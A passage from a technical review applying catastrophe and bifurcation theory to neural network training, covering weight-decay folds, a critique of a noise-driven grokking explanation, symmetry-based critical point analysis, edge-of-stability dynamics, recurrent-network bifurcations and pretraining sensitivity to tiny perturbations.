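where a and b are weights again and μ is the strength of the decay. At the origin the Hessian has eigenvalues 2(μ − s) and 2(μ + s). For μ above s the origin is therefore a minimum, and it is the only one. As μ falls below s, it turns into a saddle and two new minima move away from it, at a = b = ±√(s − μ). The learned slope, ab = s − μ, rises smoothly from 0.

This is the pitchfork bifurcation of the cusp. On the line a = b = t, the loss is s² + 4[t⁴/4 + (μ − s)t²/2], and the bracketed part is the cusp function without its tilt, the linear term. The tilt is missing because reversing the signs of both a and b leaves the loss unchanged.

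One more layer changes the result. Take three weights in a chain, with target slope 1:

L(a, b, c) = (abc − 1)² + μ(a² + b² + c²).

Write p for the product abc. Setting the gradient to zero and multiplying each equation by its own weight shows that μa², μb² and μc² all equal p(1 − p). The three weights therefore have the same size at every critical point, and apart from reversing two signs at once, a = b = c = t. Either t = 0 or

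μ = t − t⁴.

The right-hand side reaches its highest value, about 0.472, at t³ = 1/4. For any positive μ below that, two positive values of t solve the equation. The larger gives a minimum and the smaller gives a saddle. The minimum and saddle merge in a fold at μ ≈ 0.472. The loss at each of these points is 1 + p − 2p², compared with 1 at the origin. The learned solution and the zero solution therefore have equal loss when p = 1/2, at μ ≈ 0.397.

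| μ | Learned slope | Loss of learned solution | Barrier leaving it | Barrier leaving zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.896 | 0.290 | 0.711 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.654 | 0.798 | 0.230 | 0.028 |
| 0.397 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 0.45 | 0.377 | 1.093 | 0.011 | 0.104 |
| 0.472 | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

The zero solution is stable for every positive μ. Near the origin, (abc − 1)² is about 1 − 2abc, which has no quadratic terms, so the Hessian there comes entirely from weight decay and its eigenvalues all equal 2μ.

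Suppose μ is raised slowly from 0.1 in a trained network. The learned slope declines from 0.896 to 0.25 as μ reaches 0.472. Between 0.397 and 0.472, the network stays at the learned solution even though the zero solution has a lower loss. Just past 0.472, the learned solution no longer exists, and the weights fall to zero.

Lowering μ back to 0.1 makes the learned solution exist again, with a loss of 0.29 compared with 1 at zero, but gradient descent stays at zero. This hysteresis is more extreme than in the cusp, where going far enough in the other direction brings the state back. In the two-weight network, raising μ and lowering it again does restore the slope, because the origin becomes a saddle again and any small remaining weights with the same sign grow exponentially at a rate of 2(s − μ).

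With three weights, small remaining weights of size t grow only if t exceeds about μ, because below that, weight decay shrinks them faster than the data enlarges them. Weak decay therefore leaves only a small basin around zero. At μ = 0.01, the saddle has weights of about 0.01 and the barrier is about a millionth. At μ = 0 the basin disappears, but weights of 0.001 would still need about 500 units of time to grow. Deliberately pushing the weights away from zero, or drawing new random ones, would restore the solution much sooner.

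### Can folds explain grokking?

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, find the same difference between two and three layers in wider linear networks. Once the layers are balanced, the loss splits into a separate term for each pattern in the data. With N layers, a pattern of strength s and learned strength u contributes

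½(u − s)² + (Nμ/2)u^(2/N).

With two layers, each pattern appears smoothly as μ falls, but with three or more, the learned pattern disappears in a fold as μ rises. For three layers, the fold is at μ = 0.472 × s^(4/3), which agrees with the three-weight example.

They tested this on a three-layer linear network with 170 weights and two patterns, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. The formula predicts folds at μ values of about 0.411 and 0.351. They varied μ in small steps, retrained at each one, and found sharp changes in test error at 0.42 and 0.36. They describe the experiment as raising μ in one appendix and as lowering it in another. This matters because only raising μ should produce jumps at the folds. Plotting test error for both directions would have tested the hysteresis directly.

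Their explanation of grokking starts from a network trapped in a state that lacks a pattern. The network would be *metastable*, meaning that it sits in a minimum that isn't the lowest, and it would generalise only once the noise in SGD happened to carry it over the barrier. In the theory of noise-driven escape, the average waiting time τ obeys

ln τ = constant + barrier/T,

where T is an effective temperature. Ersoy and Wiesner take T to be proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Small changes in either setting could then change the delay enormously.

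To create such traps, they trained networks at a μ just above a fold, then continued training at μ = 0.32. Networks that started with random weights learned both patterns in about 10 passes through the data. Those that started with only the stronger pattern took about 5,500 passes, and those that started at zero took more than 10,000, learning one pattern at a time.

In a separate run, Ersoy and Wiesner used 25 training examples and μ = 0.0025. The test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 passes, then fell sharply towards it. This resembles grokking, except that the training error never reached zero because a linear network can't memorise its noisy examples. They take this as a sign that grokking doesn't require memorisation.

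Finally, they measured escape times at five learning rates, averaging 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in 1/T (R² = 0.991), and the slope implied a barrier of about 0.15.

These results are hard to reconcile with the theory. For a pattern of strength 0.8, the loss formula gives the learned and unlearned states equal loss at μ ≈ 0.295. At μ = 0.32, where the trapped networks escaped, the state without the weaker pattern should have a loss about 0.02 lower than the full solution's. It would then not be metastable, and noise should tend to push networks into it. One figure caption gives μ as 0.03, at which the full solution would have the lower loss, but the text and the appendix both give 0.32.

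The barrier doesn't match either. Ersoy and Wiesner calculate 0.003 for the lowest route at μ = 0.32, while their formula gives about 0.028. They attribute the much larger measured value to the curvature of the loss in the other 169 directions. But in the standard escape formula, curvature multiplies the waiting time by a factor that doesn't depend on T, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope.

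It is also unclear how batch noise could free a trapped network. At the origin of the three-weight network, the gradient of the squared error is zero on every example, whatever its label, so random batches don't move the weights. Similarly, if a wider network has learned only one pattern, and its matrices each have rank one and line up, every batch gradient keeps them that way. Such a network can learn the second pattern only from leftover weights, which weight decay shrinks while they are small, or from rounding errors. Escape requires a jump from low rank to high, but a 2023 paper by Wang and Jacot, which Ersoy and Wiesner cite, has "one-way jumps from high to low rank" in its title.

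The run that looks most like grokking may not involve noise. It used a batch size of 64 but had only 25 training examples, so unless the batches repeated examples, each one contained the whole training set and there was no batch noise. Slow growth from small leftover weights, as in the staircase of deep linear networks, could produce the same delay.

The evidence for the folds is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they explain grokking. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest testing two predictions on standard grokking tasks. Deeper networks should take longer to generalise, and the logarithm of that delay should grow in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate.

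### Changing the activation function

A network's loss also depends on its activation function, so the function's settings can serve as control parameters. Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Dynamics in Optimization Landscape of Shallow Neural Networks*, varies the slope q of a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by q. At q = 0 this is the ordinary ReLU, and at q = 1 the network is linear. The network has k inputs and k hidden neurons, and is trained to match a fixed "teacher" network of the same shape in which each hidden neuron receives one input.

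Liu reports that the best solution, an exact copy of the teacher, undergoes no bifurcation while q is between 0 and 1, the range that engineers use. Calculating the Hessian directly confirms this. For standard normal inputs its smallest eigenvalue is

(1 − q)² × (1/4 − 1/(2π)) ≈ 0.091(1 − q)²,

which is positive unless q = 1. By the implicit function theorem, a small change in the loss can then only move this solution. At q = 1 only the sum of the neurons' incoming weights affects the output, so k² − k of the k² directions become flat. With five neurons that is 20 out of 25.

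Liu also concludes that branches of new critical points leave the copy of the teacher at q = 1 and at two negative slopes, which depend on k and approach −1 as the network widens. These conclusions are unsound because they rely on some eigenvalues of the Hessian at the copy becoming negative. That can't happen, because the copy has zero loss for every q and a squared error can't be negative. The theorem therefore doesn't show that changing q creates any new solutions.

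In Alexander (2026), in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, the control is a number r that turns a linear network gradually into a nonlinear one. Each hidden neuron applies the function

(1 − r)z + r tanh z.

The network has five inputs and m hidden neurons. Its output weights are fixed, and weight decay acts on the 5m trained weights. At r = 0, only five combinations of these weights affect the output. Without weight decay, the loss would be flat in the other 5(m − 1) directions. Weight decay gives it the same small positive curvature in all of them.

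Alexander found that in a network with ten neurons, the lowest eigenvalue fell to zero at r ≈ 0.72, in only one direction out of 50. The problem can therefore be reduced to a single variable, by the same method as in the splitting lemma. Along that direction the cubic term was small compared with the quartic one, so the change was close to a pitchfork bifurcation. Alexander attributes this to tanh, whose second derivative is zero at z = 0.

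The crossing occurred in networks with up to 15 hidden neurons but not in those with 20 or more. In a wider network each neuron supplies a smaller share of the output, so its incoming weights are smaller, and tanh is almost linear for small inputs. Alexander predicts that the critical r grows in proportion to both the width and the strength of weight decay. In a wide enough network the critical r exceeds 1, so the solution stays stable all the way from the linear network to the fully nonlinear one. The numbers are less certain than the trend, since the paper gives two different slopes for this relation.

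Alexander's proof that a crossing must occur has a gap. The Hessian of the loss is the sum of three parts: a matrix built from the gradients of the network's outputs, a constant from weight decay, and a term proportional to the remaining errors. Alexander attributes the falling eigenvalue to the gradient matrix and treats the errors as negligible. But the gradient matrix can't have negative eigenvalues, so it can't lower the curvature below the constant from weight decay. Only the error term can do that, so a network that fits its data almost perfectly would have no crossing. The argument about width still holds, because the error term also shrinks as the incoming weights get smaller.

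The analysis also assumes that the original critical point still exists after its lowest eigenvalue reaches zero. An exact symmetry would guarantee this, as in the two-weight network. Alexander notes that without this assumption, varying one control usually produces a fold, in which the solution disappears instead of turning into a saddle.

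## Does the classification of catastrophes apply to neural networks?

Thom's list correctly describes the fold in the three-weight network with weight decay. The theorem behind the list assumes a smooth potential, critical points that finitely many extra terms can unfold, a small number of controls, and a family of functions without special symmetries. Applying it to training also requires the weights to follow the gradient. Real networks can violate each of these assumptions.

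### Kinks and flat lines

A network with GELU or tanh activations usually has a smooth loss, but ReLU can put kinks in the loss on a finite dataset. Minima at kinks behave in ways that Thom's list doesn't cover. For example, the minimum of |x| + bx stays at 0 while b is between −1 and 1 and disappears once b exceeds 1, whereas a minimum approaching a fold moves faster and faster before it disappears.

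Averaging the loss over all possible inputs smooths most of its kinks, but not all. *Symmetry & Critical Points for a Model Shallow Neural Network* (Arjevani and Field, 2021) studies a two-layer ReLU network that learns to copy a fixed teacher network on normally distributed inputs. Its population loss is analytic at almost every setting of the weights. The exceptions include the best solution, where the network copies the teacher exactly.

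Flat directions are a more serious problem. When the target slope is 0, the two-weight network has loss a²b², which is zero everywhere on the line b = 0. If we add εp(a), where p is any smooth function and ε is a tiny positive number, the best b for each nonzero a is still 0. The loss there is εp(a), so away from a = 0 the minima are at the minima of p. If p(a) = sin²(10πa), there is one at every nonzero multiple of 0.1, including eleven from a = 1 to a = 2. These minima stay in the same places however small ε is, even though shrinking ε makes the added function and each of its derivatives as small as we like.

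Hess and Morris explain that perturbing a degenerate point can produce either finitely or infinitely many types of local behaviour, and that Thom's universal unfoldings exist only in the finite case. The universal unfolding of x⁴ has two extra terms, whereas a²b² would need infinitely many, namely ab, every power of a and every power of b. By Cooper's theorem, the infinite case is normal for networks with more weights than data points, because their exact solutions form surfaces.

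In the two-weight network, changing the data can't produce most of these perturbations, because the data affect the loss only through ab. Changing the target slope adds a multiple of ab, and weight decay adds a multiple of a² + b². But if a direction is flat only because the training set lacks certain inputs, new data can put the solution anywhere along it. In the coin game, every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. If a small fraction of the examples now show the coin on the left, with target output t, the only remaining solution is w₁ = (1 − t)/2, w₂ = (1 + t)/2. The choice of t can put this solution at any point on the line, however small the fraction.

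### How many controls?

The limit on controls applies to the number of quantities someone varies, not the number of weights. Adjusting weight decay takes one control, while changing every label independently takes one control per label. With six or more controls, three directions can become flat at once. Cubic functions of three variables come in a continuous range of types, so even the local list becomes infinite. Hess and Morris add that families of gradient flows are generically stable with one or two controls, but not with more.

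### Working with the symmetry

General small perturbations would destroy a network's symmetries, so results about generic families are of little use for families that keep them. In *Symmetry & Critical Points*, Arjevani (2024) adapts Thom's approach by allowing only perturbations that preserve the symmetry. The main result is that critical points near a symmetric one are generically less symmetric.

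The proof draws small spheres around the symmetric point and finds where the function is stationary on each sphere. As the radius grows, these positions trace out arcs. Every other critical point near the centre lies on an arc and has at least as much symmetry as the arc. Arjevani's example is

x⁴ + x²y² + y⁴ − 2x² − 2y²,

which stays the same when x and y change places or either changes sign. The origin is a maximum with all these symmetries. Four arcs run along the axes to saddles at distance 1, and four run along the diagonals to minima at (±0.82, ±0.82). Each saddle and each minimum keeps only one reflection.

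The student–teacher network of Arjevani and Field has k inputs and k neurons. Each teacher neuron takes one input, and the outputs are added with fixed weights of 1, which removes the rescaling symmetry. Reordering the neurons or the inputs still leaves the loss unchanged. If the student's weight matrix stays the same whenever its rows and columns are reordered together, it has only two distinct entries, one on the diagonal and one off it. If one neuron and its input may differ from the rest, the matrix has five distinct entries. With 100 neurons, we can therefore look for critical points of these kinds by solving for two or five unknowns instead of 10,000.

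Arjevani and Field used this to describe several families of spurious minima, meaning local minima that are not global. In one family, all neurons but one approach the teacher's as the network grows, while the last has the wrong sign on the weight for its own input. The loss in this family shrinks like 0.3/k, whereas in other families it approaches a positive constant. Arjevani's general theory predicts which symmetries can occur near a symmetric critical point, and these match the ones found earlier in experiments with two-layer ReLU networks. The theory doesn't predict which of the possible critical points are minima.

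The number of neurons can serve as a control. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2022) studies a student network trained to match a teacher with d inputs and d neurons. It proves that adding one neuron to a student with d neurons turns the most symmetric spurious minimum into a saddle. Because of the symmetry, d − 1 eigenvalues of the Hessian become negative together, at about −0.0075 when d is large. With d = 20, the loss curves downward in 19 directions at once, whereas a generic family of functions would need 190 controls to make 19 directions flat at the same point. Spurious minima with one wrong-signed neuron are harder to remove. They occur for d ≥ 6 with no extra neurons, for d ≥ 8 with one, and not at all with two.

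These critical points keep almost the same loss but become unstable, whereas in a fold they would vanish. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the embedding principle, a related general rule that the loss of a wider network contains the critical points of all narrower ones, though the extra weights can turn minima of the narrower networks into saddles or degenerate valleys.

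The method doesn't cover some of the cases that matter most to practitioners. If the student has more neurons than the teacher, its perfect solutions form a connected set on which the Hessian always has zero eigenvalues, so Arjevani and Field restrict their analysis to spurious minima without zero eigenvalues. In a three-layer network, Arjevani later found repeated Hessian eigenvalues at trained weights that had no permutation or rescaling symmetry, so the symmetries of the weights don't explain all of the Hessian's structure in deeper networks.

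*A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits* (Liu, 2026) offers a method that can handle degenerate critical points. If a function of one variable slopes down at the left end of an interval and up at the right end, it has a critical point in between, however flat the function is there. Liu's index extends this fact, using the gradient on the boundary of a region to prove that the region contains critical points with at least a certain symmetry. The boundary must not contain any critical points, and the symmetry group must be compact, which excludes ReLU rescaling. For example, the solutions of the two-weight network form a hyperbola that runs off to infinity, so the boundary of any bounded region that includes some of them must cross the hyperbola and therefore contain critical points.

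### Removing the flat directions

We can also describe the network by quantities that its symmetries leave unchanged. For the two-weight network, the natural choice is p = ab, which turns the loss into (p − c)². This function has one ordinary minimum, and changing c only moves it, so there are no catastrophes.

The price is that p doesn't follow ordinary gradient descent. Small steps on a and b give

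dp/dt = −2(p − c)(a² + b²),

so p stops changing at a = b = 0 even when c is 1. The saddle at the origin, where training can stall, has disappeared from the simplified loss but not from the training. The simplification also fails at c = 0, where the solutions with p = 0 form two crossing lines.

Weight decay is a more practical fix, and Alexander used it to remove flat directions before looking for a bifurcation. In the two-weight network with c = 1, it replaces the hyperbola with two isolated minima, each with curvatures of 4μ and 4 − 4μ. Thom's theory then applies, but only to perturbations that are small compared with μ. If μ = 0.0001, the lower curvature is 0.0004, and an extra slope of 0.00001 along that direction moves the minimum by about 0.025. For an extra slope of 0.001, the same calculation gives 2.5, which is too far for the approximation to be valid.

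Weight decay also changes which solutions exist. In the three-weight network, zero is a minimum only because of weight decay. But weight decay leaves some flat directions. If the two matrices of an attention head share a 128-dimensional space, rotating that space changes neither their product nor the sum of their squared weights. These rotations alone can leave 8,128 flat directions.

### What critical points don't determine

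Even a complete list of critical points wouldn't determine where training ends. Hess and Morris point out that whether a critical point is degenerate depends only on the loss, but the paths between critical points also depend on how distance in weight space is measured. Optimisers that give each weight its own step size change that measure. In the two-weight network with c = 1, equal step sizes put the border between the basins at a + b = 0. Doubling a's step size moves the border to a + √2·b = 0. A network that starts at (1.2, −1) then ends on the negative branch instead of the positive one, although the loss function is the same.

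Noise adds a further difficulty. Hess and Morris study noise of constant strength in the limit where it becomes very weak. Over a fixed time, paths stay close to those of noiseless descent, so structural stability still applies. In the long run, however, the weights spend almost all their time at the lowest minimum. If two minima have losses of 0.100 and 0.101, raising the first by 0.002 moves the long-run distribution to the second, even though every critical point survives and keeps its type. SGD's noise isn't constant, so this result applies to SGD only loosely.

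### The edge of stability

Catastrophe theory also doesn't account for the finite steps used in training. Gradient descent with step size h moves away from a minimum if its largest curvature, or sharpness, exceeds 2/h. The minimum still exists and its Hessian needn't have a zero eigenvalue, so this instability isn't one of the catastrophes on Thom's list.

Surprisingly, training often continues in this regime. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the sharpness tends to rise to about 2/h and then fluctuate around that value, while the loss keeps falling in the long run. This behavior is called the edge of stability. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) explains it as an oscillation across the valley of solutions combined with a slow drift along it.

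The oscillation comes from a flip bifurcation, in which a fixed point gives way to a cycle that repeats every two steps. For a loss with a single weight, the cycle is stable just above the threshold if

3(L‴)² − L″L⁗ > 0

at the minimum, where the primes count derivatives. The loss 1 − cos x meets this condition because it flattens away from 0. Its sharpness at 0 is 1, so the threshold is h = 2, and at h = 2.1 the weight settles into jumping between about 0.54 and −0.54. The loss cosh x − 1 has the same sharpness but gets steeper away from 0, and at h = 2.1 the weight diverges.

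The two-weight network shows where the drift comes from. Continuous descent never changes a² − b², but a finite step multiplies it by exactly

1 − 4h²(ab − c)².

While the network oscillates, ab − c stays away from zero and a² − b² keeps shrinking. This pushes the weights towards a = b, where the sharpness, 2(a² + b²), is lowest.

For example, if c = 1 and h = 0.2, the threshold is 10. When training starts at (2.3, 0.45), close to a solution with sharpness 11, the loss first rises from 0.001 to about 0.15 in 17 steps. By then the drift has lowered the sharpness enough for the oscillation to die out, and the network converges to a solution with sharpness of about 9. If h were above 0.5, the network couldn't converge like this, because the threshold would be below 4, the lowest sharpness a solution can have.

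Gan proves a general version for a smooth set of minima. The sharpest direction must be unique, the loss must curve upwards in every direction that leaves the set, and the sharpness must vary along the set. A generalised form of the one-weight condition must also hold. Gradient descent then converges to some point of the set if it starts close enough to such a minimum and h is exactly 2 divided by that minimum's sharpness.

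The theorem's conditions exclude crossings such as the origin of a²b². The theorem also applies only near a minimum, whereas networks often reach the edge of stability long before they get near one. Gan leaves open why trained networks seem to satisfy the condition for stable oscillation and why their sharpness rises to the threshold.

### Deforming a loss and measuring its volume

Catastrophe theory describes how the critical points of the loss change as the loss is deformed, while singular learning theory measures the volume of nearly optimal weights for a fixed loss. The two can describe the same degenerate point very differently.

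| Loss near 0 | Extra terms needed to unfold it | Learning coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 | 1/2 |
| x⁴ (cusp) | 2 | 1/4 |
| x⁶ (butterfly) | 4 | 1/6 |
| a²b² | infinitely many | 1/2 |
| b², with a second weight a that has no effect | infinitely many | 1/2 |

For even powers of a single weight, λ falls as the number of extra terms rises. In the last two rows, the unfolding needs infinitely many terms, but λ is still finite and easy to calculate. Singular learning theory can therefore describe the flat sets of solutions that Thom's classification doesn't cover, though we can't use λ to predict where the new minima will be after a perturbation.

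Changing a control can make λ jump even when the volume at any practical tolerance hardly changes. For x⁴ + ux², λ is 1/4 at u = 0 and 1/2 for every positive u. If u = 0.01, the quadratic term is larger than the quartic one only when |x| is below 0.1, where the loss is below 0.0002. A posterior from 1,000 examples spreads over losses up to about 0.001, so it is nearly the same for this function as for x⁴, but with a million examples the two posteriors differ clearly.

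λ also doesn't indicate that a fold is approaching. In x³/3 − ax, the minimum has λ = 1/2 for every positive a. But an estimate of λ by sampling may fail before the fold, because the barrier beside the minimum shrinks as a approaches 0. At a = 0.01, the barrier is 0.0013, and a sampler with nβ below about 750 would cross it easily.

### Catastrophes by analogy

Some researchers use the names of catastrophes without checking that the mathematics applies. A convincing application identifies a potential, a state that settles in the potential's minima and a control that changes the potential, and then measures how the minima respond. Ersoy and Wiesner did this for the folds in their linear networks, with the loss as the potential, the weights as the state and weight decay as the control.

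The weights can also be the controls. In a Hopfield network, a model of memory, the neurons' activations settle into a stored pattern. Hess and Morris treat such networks as gradient systems, which makes the state and the potential clear. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) follows a network of 81 neurons that learns one set of patterns and then starts on another. The calculated bifurcation diagram shows that the network forgets a memory from the first set because a fold destroys it, 65 time units into the new training.

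*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also measures folds, in a landscape that gives the entropy of a network's attribution weights at each input. This entropy is low near individual support points and high at class boundaries. In a two-dimensional example, increasing a smoothing parameter reduced the number of critical points from nine to one, and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at the saddles approached zero at each fold. The inputs don't move downhill on this landscape, so the folds describe its shape rather than a sudden change in the network's state.

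Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies the fold to AI risk as a whole. The state might be a system's degree of misalignment, and the control might be computing power, agency or the strength of attacks. Perrier measures neither and calls the choice of control an open question. The fold also doesn't produce the behaviour the model assumes, which is a safe equilibrium below the threshold and a jump to a very large value above it. Its potential, x³ − αx, has no equilibrium when α is negative. When α is positive, the stable equilibrium is at √(α/3), which grows continuously from zero and is only 0.06 at α = 0.01. The paper's conclusion about extreme losses depends on the assumed jump.

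An informal forum report claims to find folds and cusps inside GPT-2, an early language model. Its author added a vector to the model's hidden values after prompts such as "The temperature was 98." and recorded the probability that a digit would come next. The probability was 0.88 when the vector's strength was 20 and 0.001 when it was 30. A cusp requires two controls. The report measures the first, the vector's strength, but has only a rough proxy for the second, the context of the prompt. It also doesn't identify a potential, and GPT-2 computes its output in a fixed sequence of layers rather than by settling into a minimum of one.

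The steep drop isn't evidence of a fold, because a smooth function can be steep. The softmax alone would produce such a drop if the log-odds of a digit fell steadily by about 0.9 for each unit of strength. The report found that the underlying scores change much faster in this range, which points to a nonlinearity beyond the softmax, but not to two stable states at the same setting. It also found that prompts ending a sentence needed about four times as much force to flip as prompts containing numbers, but this is a difference between prompts. Hysteresis would require the output to depend on the strengths used earlier, and GPT-2 always computes the same probabilities for the same prompt and added vector.

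## How can outputs change when the loss hardly moves?

A standard feed-forward network's scores vary continuously with its weights, so a tiny change in the weights can change behaviour abruptly only if something else acts on those scores, either a rule that selects a single option or a loop that feeds the network's output or internal state back into it. Training is also a loop, since each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

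### Near-ties and generated text

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and passes the scores through a softmax. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score. If that score leads the next one by a margin μ, the choice can't change while every score moves by less than μ/2 (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*). When the margin is 0.01, shifts of slightly more than 0.005 can change which token is picked.

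Such a change may leave the average loss the same. Suppose two continuations are equally common in the data, and the model gives every other token a negligible probability. If the first continuation's score is 0.01 higher, the probabilities are 50.25% and 49.75%. If a small change in the weights then swaps the two scores, the top token changes at every such position. The loss rises by 0.01 wherever the first continuation is correct and falls by 0.01 wherever the second is, so the average doesn't change.

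The same cancellation occurred in Opazo's three training examples. A small displacement δ of the weights changes the average loss by about ∇L·δ, and each score by about the dot product of that score's gradient with δ. With millions of weights, δ can easily be almost perpendicular to ∇L and still change many scores.

When a program instead draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, the probability of any given text changes continuously with the weights, with no such threshold.

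A single flip matters more during generation because the program appends each chosen token to the prompt and runs the model again. One changed token therefore changes the input to every later step. If each token independently had a 2% chance of flipping, a 100-token text would be unchanged with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

### Memory in recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its internal state back into itself at every step, so a small difference can build up without any choice between tokens. The smallest example has one state x and one weight w:

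x → tanh(wx).

For w between 0 and 1, the state decays to zero wherever it starts. As w passes 1, zero becomes unstable and a stable state appears on each side of it (a pitchfork bifurcation). At w = 1.01 these states are near ±0.17, and the network can hold the sign of its starting value indefinitely.

After any fixed number of steps, the state is still a continuous function of w. If the state starts at 0.17, a network with w = 1.01 keeps it there, while in one with w = 0.99 it falls to about 0.14 after 10 steps and below 0.001 after 500. A loss measured on sequences of 10 steps would be nearly the same for both networks, although only the first has a lasting memory.

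Adding a constant b inside the tanh makes a larger jump possible. For x → tanh(2x + b), the upper stable state moves gradually down to 0.71 as b falls to −0.533. That state then vanishes in a fold bifurcation, and the network drops to −0.99. According to *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023), Doya first pointed out in 1992 that training can push even a one-neuron recurrent network through a fold, which makes the loss jump. One later study found no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance, but another observed large gradients where bifurcations occur.

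Eisenmann and colleagues proved several theorems about a class of recurrent networks with ReLU activations. One of the theorems shows that the gradient of the loss explodes over long sequences as a stable state runs off to infinity. The simplest case is z → az + h, which settles at h/(1 − a). With h = 1 and a = 0.99, it settles at 100, and the derivative of that value with respect to a is 10,000. Both grow without limit as a approaches 1, so over long sequences the gradient of the loss does too.

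According to a second theorem, the gradient vanishes when a stable state reaches the kink of a ReLU and changes its behaviour there. This claim is too strong if it covers every parameter. One counterexample is a network that multiplies positive states by 0.5 and negative ones by −1.5, then adds h. For positive h, the network settles at the state 2h. This state reaches the kink at h = 0 and loses its stability. As h approaches 0, the state's derivative with respect to the multiplier 0.5 goes to zero, but its derivative with respect to h stays at 2.

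Their experiments support the link more directly. They trained a recurrent network with 272 parameters to imitate the voltage of a rodent brain cell, and the loss jumped several times. They traced one of the jumps to a stable state moving off to infinity. The simulated voltage resembled the recording just before this jump but diverged at the jump. They also proved that generalised teacher forcing can prevent this kind of bifurcation. This training method mixes the network's state at each step with a state inferred from the data, which weakens the feedback.

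### Training on after a tiny perturbation

Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight at the start of training could lead an image classifier to learn a different solution. Liu and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the middle of training. They trained a language model with 76.8 million weights on web text for 5,000 steps. At ten points during training, they made two copies of the model, moved one copy's weights in a random direction by 10⁻⁵ times the length of the weight vector, and trained both copies on identical batches.

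When they did this at step 2,000, the copies disagreed about the most probable next token at 35.7% of positions after only 200 more steps. The copies also gave different answers to 16.2% of the questions in three benchmarks. Under greedy decoding, only one prompt in 128 led both copies to the same 64 tokens. Yet such perturbations never changed the loss on held-out text by more than 0.06, or about 6% in perplexity.

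The change didn't show up in accuracy either. On 200 questions from PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56%. With only two choices, every changed answer switches between right and wrong, so 14 answers must have gone from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong. From step 4,000, the same perturbation changed none of the 200 answers.

The contrast persisted with longer training. The table gives results 1,000 steps after the perturbation. It also includes a second model, with 1.485 billion weights, whose figures are averages over several starting points and kinds of perturbation.

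| After 1,000 more steps | Small model, from step 2,000 | Small model, from step 4,000 | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tokens changed | about 27% | 1–1.5% | 2.3% |
| Generated texts identical | 0% | 75% | 64% |
| Benchmark answers unchanged | 87% | 99% | about 99% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the changed tokens and steady loss to near-ties between tokens' scores. This explanation fits the larger model better than the small one. They also compared the copies' full probability distributions using the symmetric KL divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. In the larger model it was about 0.0009. For two tokens near a tie, that corresponds to moving the gap between their scores by less than 0.1. In the small model, 200 steps after the perturbation at step 2,000, it was 0.32, which corresponds to a shift of more than 1. A shift of 1 can lower a token's probability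 from 62% to 38%. The small model's copies had therefore become substantially different models of similar quality, and their gains and losses on individual tokens nearly cancelled.

### Optimiser memory and the learning rate

The weights alone don't determine where training goes next. The optimiser in the small-model experiment, AdamW, also stores two running averages for every weight: m, for its recent gradients, and v, for their squares. Apart from weight decay and a correction early in training, each step moves the weight by the learning rate times

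m / (√v + 10⁻⁸).

When Liu and colleagues perturbed m or v instead of the weights, the copies diverged about as much. After 200 steps, the relative distance between the copies' updates, averaged over the ten starting points, was 0.51 for perturbed weights, 0.51 for m and 0.53 for v. Division by √v helps explain this. If √v is 10⁻⁶, a change of 10⁻⁷ in m changes m/√v by about 0.1. Two copies can therefore have identical weights, and so identical outputs, and still diverge as training continues.

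To find the sensitive moments in advance, Liu and colleagues calculate a score from how the weights and the optimiser's memory respond to a small push. Over the ten starting points, the score had a correlation of 0.64 with the final distance between updates, compared with 0.98 for the learning rate. When they compared training runs with different random seeds at the same step and nearly the same learning rate, a higher score went with almost no extra divergence. Under their schedule, the learning rate at step 2,000 was almost four times the rate at step 4,000, so much of the contrast between those two starting points may come from the size of the training steps.

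Liu and colleagues also used a peak learning rate 40 times lower for the larger model, an existing model called OLMo-2 1B that they continued training, than for the small one. The smaller effect in the larger model therefore doesn't show that size makes a model more stable.

Another test on the larger model used a different optimiser, Muon, for most of the weights. Giving the two copies different batches from step 1,000 changed 8.7% of top tokens after 200 steps, whereas perturbing the weights or the optimiser's memory changed at most 1.9%. Ordinary variation in the training data can therefore change outputs more than a small one-off perturbation does.

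This test also casts doubt on whether training simply magnifies the initial perturbation. If it did, perturbations of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ would lead to distances that differ a hundredfold, but at step 250 the copies' weights were about 2 × 10⁻⁴ (0.02%) apart whether the perturbation was 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. Liu and colleagues describe similar flat responses in the small model as saturation, meaning that the copies had already moved too far apart for the initial size to matter. That explanation is less convincing when the weights differ by so little. Rounding might explain the result. The models ran partly in a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits, so even the smallest perturbation changes how some numbers round, and the resulting errors don't depend much on its size. Repeating the test at higher precision would help to settle this.

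Liu and colleagues suppressed most of the divergence in the small model, but the final validation loss rose by 0.11, or about 12% in perplexity. During the stretches of training with high scores, they lowered the learning rate, reduced the influence of past gradients and limited the size of each step. For the perturbation at step 2,000, this cut the share of changed top tokens from 35.7% to 0.83% and raised the share of identical texts from 0.8% to 88%. Making the same changes where gradients were largest instead left slightly fewer top tokens changed (0.76%) but also fewer texts identical (about 80%).

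If flips were independent, as the simple calculation assumes, a 0.83% chance per token would leave only 59% of 64-token texts unchanged, well below the measured 88%. Flips may cluster in a few texts, or near-ties may be rarer in the model's own output than in the web text where Liu and colleagues counted disagreements.

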